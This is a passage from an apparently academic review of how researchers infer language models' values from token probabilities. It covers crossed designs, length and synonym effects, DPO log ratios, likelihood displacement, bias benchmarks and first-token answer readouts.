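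*Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (Li and Kim, 2026) tested whether such a classifier was detecting probability instead of grammaticality. Training it on improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones lowered its accuracy by at most 3.2 percentage points in any of 25 models. With a fixed threshold, however, the classifier was generally less accurate than comparing probabilities within minimal pairs. These findings partly answer the objection, because they show that many models represent grammaticality separately from probability, even though no cut-off on the probabilities would reveal it.

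### Why values are harder to isolate

Hu and colleagues discuss only grammar, so applying their framework to values is an argument by analogy, and one with little precedent. In *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains*, Katz (2026) observes that researchers have largely confined minimal pairs to grammar. Katz extends them to tasks such as detecting figurative language, but not to values.

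Consider "Breaking the promise was wrong" and "Breaking the promise was fine". Both are grammatical, so neither carries a penalty for an error, and the framework gives

log P(… wrong) − log P(… fine) ≈ log P(m₁) − log P(m₂)

where m₁ and m₂ are the two messages. In the grammar case, the researcher wanted the message to cancel. Here the message is the whole difference. Holding it fixed would mean comparing two sentences with the same verdict, which would reveal nothing about the model's values. But if the message varies, so does everything that affects how often people express it. People may mention broken promises mostly when they have a complaint, for instance, and say nothing when nobody minded.

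An uncontrolled comparison can give an implausible picture of a model's values. *Histoires Morales* (2025) compared the probabilities of moral and immoral actions. In English, the base Mistral model gave the moral action the higher average token probability in only 44% of cases. With other scores the figure was about half, and correcting for length made almost no difference. If these probabilities measured values, Mistral would be indifferent to right and wrong. A simpler explanation is that writers describe bad behaviour about as readily as good behaviour.

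A higher probability for "Breaking the promise was wrong" has at least three readings:

- **Often written.** The training text contains this statement, or others like it, more often than the alternative.
- **Believed true.** The model treats the statement as correct, so it relies on it when answering questions and drawing conclusions.
- **Endorsed.** The model has a value disposition against breaking promises, which affects what it recommends and does.

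The first two readings can differ even for plain facts. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues, 2025) reports conditions in which every model tested did worse than chance at ranking unlikely events above impossible ones. The models gave a higher probability to a car getting a parking ticket from "the brake" than from "the explorer". The association between "brake" and cars appears to matter more here than whether a brake could issue a ticket. "Wrong" might likewise follow "breaking the promise" because the words tend to occur together.

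Researchers could also ask the model whether a statement is true, but the answers may be unstable. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Maynard and colleagues, 2025) tested how 21 models judged true statements with and without 100 other statements placed before the question. Some of these described familiar fiction, such as the location of Bikini Bottom, while others described invented places that the models were unlikely to have seen in training. The invented ones generally disrupted the models' judgments more, and models often withdrew more than half of their earlier "true" verdicts. Truth judgments are useful extra evidence, but they also depend on context.

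Belief and endorsement are even harder to separate when the statement is about right and wrong. A swindler may sincerely believe that breaking promises is wrong and still break them. Similarly, a model could reliably report which acts people condemn without having any tendency to avoid those acts itself. The probability it assigns to a moral statement cannot show whether it has that tendency, because the tendency concerns what the model does elsewhere.

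### Crossing the value with something else

A *crossed design* can rule out some of the competing explanations. The researcher varies two features in every combination and checks for an *interaction*, which means that the effect of one feature depends on the other. In the following example, which uses invented log probabilities, the two features are the verdict and the action.

| | "… was wrong" | "… was fine" | Difference |
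| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Breaking the promise …" | −21 | −24 | 3 |
| "Keeping the promise …" | −25 | −23 | −2 |

In the first row, "wrong" is about 20 times as probable as "fine" after "Breaking the promise was". If this were only because "wrong" is a common way to end such sentences, it should have a similar advantage after "Keeping the promise was", but there it is less probable than "fine". The interaction is 3 − (−2) = 5, so the odds of "wrong" over "fine" are e⁵, or about 150, times as high for breaking the promise as for keeping it. If the second row had been −22 and −25, the difference would have been 3 in both rows and the interaction zero. The preference for "wrong" would then not have depended on whether the promise was broken or kept.

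Crossing also removes the need to decide how much to correct for word frequency. Each of the four phrases appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign in the calculation, so their unigram probabilities cancel. If all four sentences have the same number of tokens, the interaction has the same sign for every choice of β and γ in MORCELA.

But the interaction can't show that the model endorses keeping promises. Crossing removes the separate effects of the action and the verdict, but not the effect of how often people write the two together. People presumably write "Breaking the promise was wrong" far more often than "Keeping the promise was wrong", and a model that had only learned how often people write each combination would produce the same table. A model that believed promise-breaking is wrong by most people's standards would also produce it.

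Further features can narrow the possibilities:

- **Topic.** "Breaking the record was wrong" tests whether "wrong" simply goes with "breaking". Using promises about loans, visits and secrets tests whether the result extends beyond one stock example.
- **Speaker.** After "The swindler thought that", a good predictor of text should make "fine" more probable. If the verdict changes with every speaker, including when the assistant speaks for itself, the model may only be predicting what each character would say.
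- **Wording.** "It was wrong to break the promise" and "She should have kept her word" should give similar results if the contrast reflects a stable disposition.

The researcher then calculates the interaction for many items and tests whether its average is large compared with its variation between items. A contrast that persisted through all these changes would be hard to attribute to a single phrase, but it could still reflect a moral view that is common in print across many topics and wordings.

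Linguists have begun to use a similar approach for grammar. *FreqBLiMP* (2026) varies how rare the content words in a minimal pair are, and measures both the probability of the grammatical sentence and how much more probable it is than the ungrammatical one. Rare words could lower the grammatical sentence's probability without affecting that difference.

### Crossed designs applied to values

Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) used a crossed design in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* to test whether models process moral judgments differently from other judgments. One of their moral pairs contrasts comforting a crying child with mocking one. Other pairs concern prudence, manners, taste or evidence. One of these contrasts inspecting a tent before a camping trip with forgetting it. Each phrase appears both with and without the word "morally" before the verdict.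 Five people who didn't know the intended categories rated the pairs, and 227 of the 242 passed. The researchers measured the model's verdict as the total probability of 14 approving words minus that of 14 disapproving ones.

The researchers then looked for the parts of the network that produced the verdict. They ran the model on the worse version of each pair, but replaced the output of one *attention head*, a component that brings in information from earlier tokens, with its output on the better version. In a preliminary test on Llama-3.2-1B, these swaps changed moral verdicts 2.25 times as much as verdicts in control sentences about neutral matters, but the control sentences also had different endings and answer words. When the controls were non-moral norms with the same endings and answer words, the ratio fell to 1.03, which gave little evidence that the heads specialised in morality.

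In the main study of 14 models, Liga and colleagues tested the ten heads in each model that an earlier search had identified as moral. These heads accounted for about the same share of the total effect in moral pairs as in pairs about other norms, with a ratio of 1.00 when the word "morally" was included and 0.90 when it wasn't. So a model may use much the same machinery to put "wrong" after a broken promise as to judge a forgotten tent. This helps explain how the verdict arises, but it doesn't show whether the model has any tendency to keep promises.

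*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing values themselves. It compared Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B on 82 nouns related to agency, such as "success", or to communion, such as "love". Half of the 54 prompts asked for something positive, such as the greatest thing ever, and half for something negative, such as the worst. For positive prompts, Llama ranked agency words higher than Gemma did, and Gemma ranked communion words higher. For negative prompts, the pattern reversed. If Llama were simply more likely to produce agency words, it would have ranked them higher for both kinds of prompt.

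Christian and colleagues studied ten reward models, the networks that score responses during post-training, and the same check made one of their results less convincing. With positive prompts, the models built on Llama ranked words about authority higher than the models built on Gemma did, while the Gemma models ranked words about loyalty and sanctity higher. But these differences went in the same direction with negative prompts. Positive prompts alone would have suggested that the models differ in values, but they may just give some groups of words higher scores whatever the question.

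Even the reversal for agency and communion could come from the training text, if Llama's contained more praise of freedom and success than Gemma's. Researchers could again measure only the change that post-training makes, this time in the interaction. If the promise example gave 5 before post-training and 7 after, they would count only the increase of 2. This would remove much of the influence of what people commonly write. But Christian and colleagues found the same reversal in the base versions of Gemma and Llama, and reward models trained from the post-trained versions often kept the difference. If models acquire some of their values in pretraining, subtracting the base model's result would also remove evidence of those values.

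## Scoring whole answers to moral and political questions

A bare statement such as "Breaking the promise was wrong" could come from almost any kind of text. Researchers can narrow the context by putting a question first, then compare the probabilities of complete answers. For example, they might ask "Should the rich pay more tax?" and compare "Yes, they can afford it" with "No, they already pay enough". The result depends on how they combine the token probabilities into a score and what baseline they subtract.

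### Sums, averages and characters

To score an answer, researchers run the model on the question followed by the answer and add up the log probabilities of the answer's tokens. Some use this sum as the score, while others divide it by the answer's length in tokens or characters. The character count stays the same when two models split the answer into tokens differently.

These three scores can pick three different winners. Take the question "May you lie to spare a friend's feelings?" and some invented log probabilities:

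| Answer | Tokens | Characters | Sum | Per token | Per character |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Never" | 1 | 5 | −2.0 | −2.0 | −0.40 |
| "Yes, if it is kind" | 6 | 18 | −6.0 | −1.0 | −0.33 |
| "Only in extraordinary circumstances" | 4 | 35 | −8.4 | −2.1 | −0.24 |

The answer with the score closest to zero ranks first. The sum favors the answer that forbids the lie, the average per token favors the one that allows a kind lie, and the average per character favors the one that allows a lie only in rare cases. Dividing by characters helps this last answer most because its long words are single tokens.

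Only the sum directly reflects how often the model would write each answer. At temperature 1, the model would begin its reply with "Never" about 55 times as often as with "Yes, if it is kind". Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* that it is unclear how anyone would sample text from length-adjusted probabilities, such as those based on averages. A preference that appears only after averaging may therefore never show up in the model's replies.

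The choice between summing and averaging matters for real models too. Chen and colleagues took pairs of answers where people had preferred one, and checked how often four post-trained models gave that answer the higher probability. When token log-probabilities were summed, the models did so 40% to 42% of the time, so they seemed to disagree with people more often than not. Averaging per token raised this to 53% or 54%. People usually prefer the longer answer, and its extra tokens lower its sum.

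Averaging may also overcorrect for length. *On the Step Length Confounding in LLM Reasoning Data Selection* (2026) found that tokens near the end of a response have higher log probabilities than earlier ones, presumably because the preceding text makes them easier to predict. Longer responses therefore tend to get higher averages. The finding comes from long chains of reasoning, but if it also holds for moral advice, a long answer would score higher than a short one that reaches the same verdict.

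### Competition between synonyms

A person taking a multiple-choice test picks the best option on the list, but a language model spreads its probability over every possible string, including good answers that aren't listed. In *Surface Form Competition*, Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) give the example of a question about what a person should use to submerge himself in water. The only sensible option is "Whirlpool bath", but a model may put much of its probability on "Bathtub", which isn't an option. This leaves less for "Whirlpool bath", so "Puddle", another of the options, may score higher.

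Holtzman and colleagues call this *surface form competition* because different wordings of one idea compete for a fixed amount of probability. When asked for the most populous nation in North America, GPT-3 gave "USA" a higher probability than "Canada". When the researchers replaced "USA" with "U.S. of A.", GPT-3 gave "Canada" the higher probability.

Moral language has many synonyms, so the problem should be common there. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.06 to each of "wrong", "immoral", "unethical", "unacceptable" and "bad", and 0.10 to "fine". Disapproval is three times as likely as approval, yet "fine" is more likely than any single disapproving word. Adding up the synonyms' probabilities solves this, as Liga and colleagues did with 14 approving and 14 disapproving words. But this can't be done fully for whole answers, because nobody can list every way of saying, for example,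 that the rich should pay more tax.

Holtzman and colleagues proposed a correction that doesn't require a list:

corrected score = log P(answer | question) − log P(answer | neutral context)

The neutral context is a short phrase that fits the task but leaves out the question's content. For "The bar closed because", it is "because". The correction resembles SLOR, but uses the answer's probability in the neutral context instead of word frequencies. An unusual wording such as "Whirlpool bath" is improbable in both contexts, so its rarity largely cancels out.

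The researchers tested their explanation by reversing some questions. After "The bar closed because", GPT-3 gave "it was 3 AM" a log probability of about −16 and "it was 3:30 AM" about −20, although both are equally good reasons. They then put the reason first and scored "the bar closed" as the continuation, which got a log probability of about −12 with either time. The two reasons no longer competed for probability because the model was scoring the same string in both cases.

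The evidence is weaker across the whole set of such questions. If competition were the main reason that raw probabilities do badly, reversing the questions should have raised their accuracy, but it did so in only four of eight models. Using raw probabilities, the largest GPT-3 model got 85.2% right in the original order and 83.6% in the reversed order. Using the corrected score, it got 89.2% right in the original order. Reversal can make the phrasing less natural, which may have hidden some of the benefit.

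The correction itself did well. Holtzman and colleagues compared scoring methods on 16 sets of questions with known answers, using GPT-2 and GPT-3 models of eight sizes. Depending on the model, the corrected score was the best or joint best on 62.5% to 87% of the sets. The exceptions are informative, as these accuracies for the largest GPT-3 model show:

| Question set | Sum | Average per token | Corrected |
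| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenBookQA (science facts) | 33.2% | 43.8% | 58.0% |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 61.0% | 57.4% | 66.7% |
| HellaSwag (continuing a passage) | 57.6% | 77.2% | 53.5% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 73.5% | 67.0% | 63.3% |

In HellaSwag, many wrong continuations are on topic but strange in themselves, so subtracting how natural a continuation sounds discards useful evidence. In ARC Easy, the right answer is often a stock phrase that would be probable after almost any science question, and subtracting that general probability lowered accuracy by ten percentage points. The same subtraction removed an irrelevant influence in two of these sets but some of the useful evidence in the other two, and telling these cases apart required the answer key.

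### What a neutral context removes

Moral questions come without an answer key. Suppose a researcher describes a person who lies to a burglar and ends with "This action is". The neutral context is "This action is" on its own. The model gives these invented probabilities:

| Answer | After the question | After the neutral context | Ratio | Corrected score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "wrong" | 0.10 | 0.08 | 1.25 | 0.22 |
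| "permissible" | 0.01 | 0.002 | 5 | 1.61 |

The raw probability of "wrong" is ten times that of "permissible". The corrected score is higher for "permissible", because the details of the case made that answer five times as probable and barely changed the probability of "wrong".

Both results are accurate, but they measure different things. A person who asked this model about the burglar would get the answer "wrong" far more often than "permissible". The corrected score excludes the model's preference between those answers before it sees the case, and measures only how the details of the case shift that preference. Here they shift it towards "permissible".

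Whether the starting point is part of a value disposition depends on why "wrong" has a probability of 0.08 in the neutral context. If it is simply a common word after "is", the subtraction removes a nuisance. But the model might also condemn most things people ask it about, in which case the subtraction removes part of the disposition. Suppose a judge convicts 95% of defendants and has a 96% chance of convicting the next one. Subtracting the usual rate helps in assessing the evidence against that defendant, but is much less useful for finding out whether the judge is harsh.

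To help separate these explanations, the researcher could start by trying other neutral contexts, since the choice affects the result. In this example, "wrong" would again score higher than "permissible" if its neutral probability were below 0.02 and the neutral probability of "permissible" were unchanged. Holtzman and colleagues found that estimates of an answer's probability with no context varied wildly, so they used a phrase from the task instead.

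Next, the researcher could ask about harmless acts, such as watering a neighbour's plants. A model that calls these "wrong" too has either a habit of using the word or a very severe outlook. Rephrasing the question, for example as "Should she have done it?", would help to tell the two apart, because a model with only the verbal habit should no longer condemn the act.

### The earlier model as a baseline

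Researchers can also keep the question and change the model. They put the same question to the model as it was before training on human preferences and subtract that log probability:

log π(y | x) − log π_base(y | x)

Here *x* is the question, *y* is an answer, π is the trained model's probability and π_base is the earlier model's. This *tuned-to-base log ratio* has a mathematical justification that the neutral context lacks. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) shows that, under ideal training, the ratio equals the reward for each answer, apart from a scale factor and a constant for each question.

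The argument starts from the goal of the reward stage. For each question, training maximises the average reward minus the penalty for drifting from the earlier model:

Σ π(y | x) r(x, y) − β Σ π(y | x) log [π(y | x) / π_base(y | x)]

Both sums run over all possible answers. The formula given earlier for the ideal solution left out the total that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Written in full, it defines a distribution π\*:

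π\*(y | x) = π_base(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is that total, Σ π_base(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β). Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log [π\*(y | x) / π_base(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

Putting this expression for the reward back into the goal cancels π_base and leaves

β log Z(x) − β Σ π(y | x) log [π(y | x) / π\*(y | x)]

Training can't change the first term, because Z(x) depends only on the earlier model and the rewards. The sum in the second term measures how far π is from π\*. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two are identical. The best possible model is therefore π\* itself, and for that model

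r(x, y) = β log [π(y | x) / π_base(y | x)] + a constant for the question

The constant cancels only when researchers compare answers to the same question. If an answer about taxes has a log ratio of 2 and an answer about lying has a log ratio of 1, the answer about taxes didn't necessarily receive more reward.

This baseline can change the result. In an invented example, the question is whether the government should raise taxes to pay for health care.

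| Answer | Before training | After training | Ratio | Log ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A: "No" | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.83 | −0.18 |
| B: "Yes" | 0.1 | 0.3 | 3 | 1.10 |

The model still answers "No" more often than "Yes". But the log ratio is 1.28 higher for "Yes", so training rewarded "Yes" more than "No", by 1.28 times β. A researcher would conclude that the model opposes the tax from the final probabilities alone, but that it supports the tax from the log ratios alone.

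How strongly people favoured "Yes" depends on β. Rafailov and colleagues use the Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula in which the chance that a rater prefers one answer depends on the difference in reward:

P(rater prefers B to A) = 1 / (1 + exp(r_A − r_B))

With β at 1, the probabilities in the table imply that raters preferred "Yes" 78% of the time. With β at 0.1, which Rafailov and colleagues use by default, the figure is 53%. The same change in the model could thus reflect a clear majority or a near tie.

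The formula requires the model from which the reward stage started, which developers have usually already trained on example answers. Using the original base model instead would mix the effects of those examples with the effects of the reward.

### Training that stops short of the ideal

The derivation assumes that training reaches the best possible model. Chen and colleagues calculated what that model would do and compared it with what real models do. If a share α of raters prefer answer B, ideal training changes the odds as follows:

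new odds of B over A = old odds × (α / (1 − α))^(1/β)

In the tax example, the earlier model favoured "No" by 6 to 1. With β at 0.1, a 54.5% majority for "Yes" would be enough to make "Yes" the more probable answer after ideal training.

Real models rarely change their rankings so readily. For the four post-trained models in the study, Chen and colleagues estimated that ideal training would give the preferred answer the higher summed probability in 93% to 99% of pairs, at the median of the settings they considered. The models actually did so in 40% to 42% of pairs. Across summed and averaged scores, the gap between ideal and actual results ranged from 19 to 59 percentage points.

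To find out why, the researchers trained models with *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues based on the formula above. DPO adjusts the language model directly, without a separate reward model, so that the log ratio of the preferred answer rises above that of the rejected one. When they trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model this way, the gap between the two log ratios widened steadily. But when the model did best on new data, it had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs it had ranked wrongly at the start.

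The size of the initial error explains much of this. DPO minimises a loss that starts at 0.693 for every pair and falls as the margin grows. If *c* is the log odds by which the earlier model favours the wrong answer, the ranking changes only once the loss falls to −log σ(βc), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). With odds of 6 to 1 and β at 0.1, the loss has to fall to 0.608. Long answers can differ by 50 in log probability, and if that difference favours the wrong answer, the loss has to fall to 0.007. Chen and colleagues found that the pairs hardest to correct were substantially longer.

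The final ranking of two answers therefore depends heavily on the earlier model, which is a reason to use the log ratio to see what training changed. The size of the ratio is less reliable, because a small value may mean either that the reward was small or that training stopped before the model had fully adjusted to it.

### Answers the ratio has not seen

A log ratio may also reflect the particular words in the training answers. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* with prompts asking whether a model agrees with a statement. They wrote four answers expressing agreement and four expressing disagreement, and trained four small models to prefer agreement. The log ratio identified the agreeing answer every time when the answers had their original wording, but only about 2% of the time when they were paraphrased.

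Guessing would have been right half the time, so training had pushed the paraphrases in the wrong direction. Raising the probability of one way to agree takes probability from other words that could appear in the same place, including other ways to agree. Subtracting the earlier model's log probability doesn't remove this surface form competition, because the competition took place during training.

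Ordinary reward models, which compute a score from the network's internal representation of the whole answer, made no mistakes on the paraphrases. Both methods used the same training data and language models, so these can't explain the failure. The test with eight hand-written answers was extreme. In a more realistic experiment with a large collection of chat answers, log ratios again tended to do worse than reward models on paraphrases and translations, but did as well or better on new subjects, such as mathematics and code.

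Log ratios can also favour the correct answer when the model never writes it. In another experiment, Razin and colleagues trained a model to recognise routes that visit every point in a network once and return to the start. Its log ratios identified the valid route in 99.3% of new pairs, but the model didn't produce a single valid route itself. If training raises an answer's probability from one in a trillion to one in a billion, the answer becomes a thousand times more likely but still almost never appears.

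A model can therefore have a high log ratio on "I would report my own mistake" and still almost never say so. The researcher also has to look at the final probabilities, and preferably at some generated replies.

### Length comes back

Subtracting the earlier model's log probability doesn't fully correct for length, even though both models score the same tokens, because small changes to each token's probability accumulate. If training makes every token in an answer 2% more probable, a 100-token answer becomes about 7 times as probable and a 200-token answer about 52 times.

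*LaSeR* (2025) found this pattern in a model trained to solve mathematics problems. In 32 attempts at one competition problem, the log ratio rose with the number of tokens, and longer attempts tended to end with higher values. Wrong solutions are generally longer than correct ones, so the ratio was a poor guide to correctness.

Preference training can also make the model itself wordier. Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, used two datasets in which people slightly preferred longer answers. The preferred answers averaged 79.6 tokens and the rejected ones 75.7 in a collection of conversations, compared with 37.9 and 35.2 in a collection of summaries. DPO greatly exaggerated this small difference, and the trained models wrote answers about twice as long on average.

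Park and colleagues fixed this by charging the model a constant α for each token. The penalty brought lengths back close to those of the earlier model, and at matched lengths it raised the share of comparisons that the model won by up to about 20%, with GPT-4 as the judge. It also changes the formula for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log [π(y | x) / π_base(y | x)] + α × length + a constant for the question

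A researcher who doesn't know about the penalty would underestimate the reward for long answers. Other changes to the training method also alter the formula, so converting a log ratio into a reward requires knowing how the developer trained the model.

The effect of length on reward is hard to remove because length is partly a sign of quality. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collects evidence that reward models' scores have tracked length since human feedback was first used on language models. It also cites experiments with two corrections, one that balanced lengths in the training data and one that scored length separately. Both weakened the link between reward and length, but they also made the reward models less accurate overall and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where people wanted the longer response. A longer answer to a moral question may likewise earn a higher reward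 because it is padded or because it considers more of the people affected.

### When preferred answers become less probable

In the tax example, training made the preferred answer more probable, but it often makes it less probable. DPO rewards a growing gap between the two log ratios, and the gap can grow while both answers lose probability. If the preferred answer falls from 0.5 to 0.05 and the rejected one from 0.4 to 0.004, the gap grows by 2.3, but most of the probability has moved to answers the researcher isn't looking at.

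Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this *likelihood displacement*. They trained three models on a single prompt at a time, with one-word answers, and recorded the largest fall in the preferred word's probability, averaged over ten runs:

| Model | Preferred word | Rejected word | Probability of preferred word | Words that gained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
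| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 to 0.03 | other forms of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | "No" after a space, forms of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | forms of "no", "yes", "Yeah" |

In Llama, the probability moved from "Yes" to versions of the word with different capitalization or a space in front, so the answer still meant "yes". A researcher who scored only the exact token "Yes" would have wrongly reported a collapse in agreement. In the other two models, some of the probability went to words with the opposite meaning.

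The opposite word can become more likely because of how the network represents words. It stores a list of numbers for each word, and training moves the output along the difference between the preferred word's list and the rejected word's. When the two words are similar, much of what their lists share cancels, and the remaining direction may line up better with a third word's list than with the preferred word's.

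The same thing can happen with longer answers. Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to prefer some refusals of unsafe requests over other answers, and the share of unsafe requests it refused fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Removing the pairs of answers that the model represented most similarly prevented the drop. According to *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026), several research groups blame similar pairs for this problem, though they measure similarity differently. Pairs such as "Lying is wrong here" and "Lying is fine here" are useful for measuring values because they are so similar, but training on them may make both less likely.

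Later papers further explain why training can lower the probability of an answer that people like. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) shows that a training step raises an answer's probability if people choose it more often than the current model implies, and lowers it if they choose it less often. An answer that most people like can therefore lose probability if the model overestimates how often people choose it. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) traces a significant part of the fall to a few outlier tokens. An answer's score may therefore drop sharply because of one or two words, even if the probability of its message barely changes.

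Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, found a more basic cause of displacement. DPO is meant to keep the model close to its earlier version on all possible answers, but they proved that its loss is equally consistent with a weaker goal that restrains the model only on the answers in the training data. Under that goal, if some answer outside the training data has at least as high a reward, the best model gives every training answer at most 37% of its earlier probability. They designed a different penalty to prevent this. In a test on summaries of Reddit posts, it reduced displacement and performed about as well as DPO.

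Their penalty also gives a different formula for the reward, with (log t)/t in place of log t, where t is the ratio of new to old probability. In the tax example, the reward difference between "Yes" and "No" would be 0.59β instead of 1.28β, even though the model's probabilities before and after training are the same in both calculations.

*DPO-Shift* (2025) reports that displacement also occurs on test data, where the likelihoods of both preferred and rejected answers fall sharply. Researchers who compare two fixed answers should therefore check the pair's total probability. If it has dropped from 0.9 to 0.05, the comparison describes only a small part of the model's output, and sampled replies will be more informative.

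### Values inherited from pretraining

Like any score that subtracts an earlier model's log-likelihoods, the log ratio also leaves out values acquired in pretraining. In the tax example, it leaves out the earlier model's preference for "No", even though that preference still determines most of the replies.

Christian and colleagues tested how much training it takes to remove such inherited leanings. They built reward models from Llama and Gemma with identical data and settings, and tracked how highly each ranked the agency and communion words during training. The gap between the two families was widest at the start, then narrowed until about a third of the way through, when it stabilised without closing.

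In their experiments, it took about 100,000 preference pairs or more to largely remove the difference between reward models built on Llama and Gemma. Those built on Qwen still differed from both after 100,000 pairs. A striking gap also remained between Llama and Gemma reward models that other researchers had trained on more than 630,000 pairs with a different method, which may preserve more of the original model.

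If developers use a separate reward model, the reward recovered from the log ratio would mix the raters' preferences with what the reward model had inherited, even after ideal training. The log ratio can't separate the two.

### Measuring social bias with likelihoods

Benchmarks for social bias have used likelihoods for years, and they face most of these problems at once. StereoSet, a well-known example, gives the model a context that mentions a social group, followed by a stereotypical, an anti-stereotypical or an unrelated continuation. The original method compares the likelihoods of the stereotypical and anti-stereotypical versions, and an unbiased model should favour each about half the time. The unrelated version checks whether the model understands the context.

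*Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) reports that, when tokenized for the Llama 3 models, stereotypical continuations average 9.9 tokens, anti-stereotypical ones 10.5 and unrelated ones 8.2. If each token contributes about −3 to the log probability, summed scores would favor the stereotypical version over the anti-stereotypical one by 1.8, and the unrelated version over the stereotypical one by 5.1, because of length alone. A model could therefore appear to prefer stereotypes to anti-stereotypes, and unrelated text to both, because of these differences in length.

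The same study checked whether length explained the StereoSet results of five reward models. For each pair of texts, it fitted

log odds of preferring the first text = b₀ + b₁ × difference in length

The number b₀ estimates the preference at equal length. Adjusting for length changed the StereoSet scores by at most 0.11, and a comparison of texts with matched lengths showed a preference in the same direction as the original comparison. On pairs of scenarios that test utilitarian judgments, every model preferred the longer text, with b₁ between 0.07 and 0.14 per token. At that rate, ten extra tokens would multiply the odds in favor of the longer text by about two to four. But the scenarios in each pair were almost equally long, so the adjustment changed accuracy by at most 0.03.

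These results are reassuring about reward models, which give one score to a whole text, but less so about likelihoods. A summed log probability falls with every token, so longer answers tend to get lower scores. Even if the answers were the same length, word frequency would still affect their likelihoods. Researchers could check for this by replacing the group in the context and testing whether the stereotypical continuation is still more likely, as in the crossed designs for moral statements.

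Few studies test whether a likelihood-based score can detect a known difference in values. Christian and colleagues tested this for a variant of the log ratio that compares two different models. The simple ratio gives too much weight to improbable tokens. A nonsense token whose probability is one in a billion in one model and one in a million in the other has a log ratio of 6.9, while a word whose probability rises from 0.2 to 0.6 has a log ratio of only 1.1. They therefore multiplied each log ratio by the token's average probability in the two models, which gives the word a score of 0.44 and the nonsense token a score close to zero.

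To test the weighted score, the researchers trained a copy of Gemma to use ten words about authority more often. The score identified those words better than every alternative they tried. They then used it to compare the original Gemma and Llama models on the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" In all 21 pairings of models of different sizes, the score associated "Freedom" more with Llama and "Love" more with Gemma.

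The test shows that the weighted score can find words that training has made more probable. The test is weaker evidence about values, because the altered copy of Gemma had learned to produce ten words and might not favour authority in any other way. The result for "Freedom" and "Love" was consistent, so the difference between the two models is unlikely to be due to chance, but it doesn't establish that Llama would give more weight to freedom when advising someone choosing between a career abroad and a family at home.

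## Reading a choice from the first token

When researchers score whole answers, longer answers lose probability because of their length, and synonyms split probability between them. Researchers can avoid both problems by giving each answer a one-token label, such as "A" or "B", and comparing the probabilities of the labels. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, call this method the de facto standard for surveying a language model.

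### How the method works

The researcher writes a prompt with the question, the labelled options and an ending such as "Answer:", then reads the model's probability for each label as the next token, without sampling any text. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, so the researcher renormalizes them by dividing each by their sum.

Suppose a model is asked whether to report a friend's petty theft, with "A" for reporting it and "B" for keeping quiet. If "A" has probability 0.72 and "B" has 0.24, the renormalized values are 0.75 and 0.25. They are the same if "A" has 0.06 and "B" has 0.02, but the model would then start its reply with something other than a label 92% of the time.

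The main advantage of reading a choice from the first token is that a single query gives a graded answer. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, gave five models pairs of wrongdoings labelled "1" and "2" and asked which was morally worse. With human participants, they would have had to repeat each question many times to estimate how often people chose each option. The label probabilities give this frequency directly, and they distinguish a 55% choice from a 95% choice, which might look the same in a single written answer.

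The method assumes that the first token of a reply gives the model's choice. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (Cappelletti, Poppi et al., 2025) describes two ways this can fail. A reply may begin "I believe the answer is A", so the most probable first token isn't a label. Or it may begin "A possible answer could be C", where the first token matches the label A but is an article.

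### Disagreement with the written answer

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, tested the assumption by letting models finish their replies. They asked six post-trained models from the Llama 2 and Mistral families 414 opinion questions on public issues, with the options in ten different orders. A classifier that was 99% accurate on hand-labelled replies then identified the option selected in each reply.

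The most probable label often differed from the written choice. The mismatch rate was 66.2% for the Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters and 13.3% for the one with 70 billion. Refusals explain much of the mismatch. The smaller model declined to answer about half the questions, and a refusal usually starts with ordinary words, regardless of whether "A" or "B" is more probable. But a considerable part of the mismatch remained after the researchers excluded refusals.

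Stricter instructions, such as asking the model to start with a single letter, reduced the mismatch for five of the six models. Showing the model an example of the format worked less well. When the example ended in "Answer: C", the first token indicated "C" about 85% of the time for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, compared with 32% under the strict instruction, although the model's written answers were spread more evenly. A researcher relying on the first token could have mistaken the effect of the example for a political opinion.

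Opinion questions have no answer key, so the mismatch alone doesn't show which reading is better. On a test of academic knowledge, which does have an answer key, the smallest Llama 2 model scored 41.0% when graded on its written answers but only 34.9% when graded on first-token probabilities. The first-token method therefore understated what this model could do.

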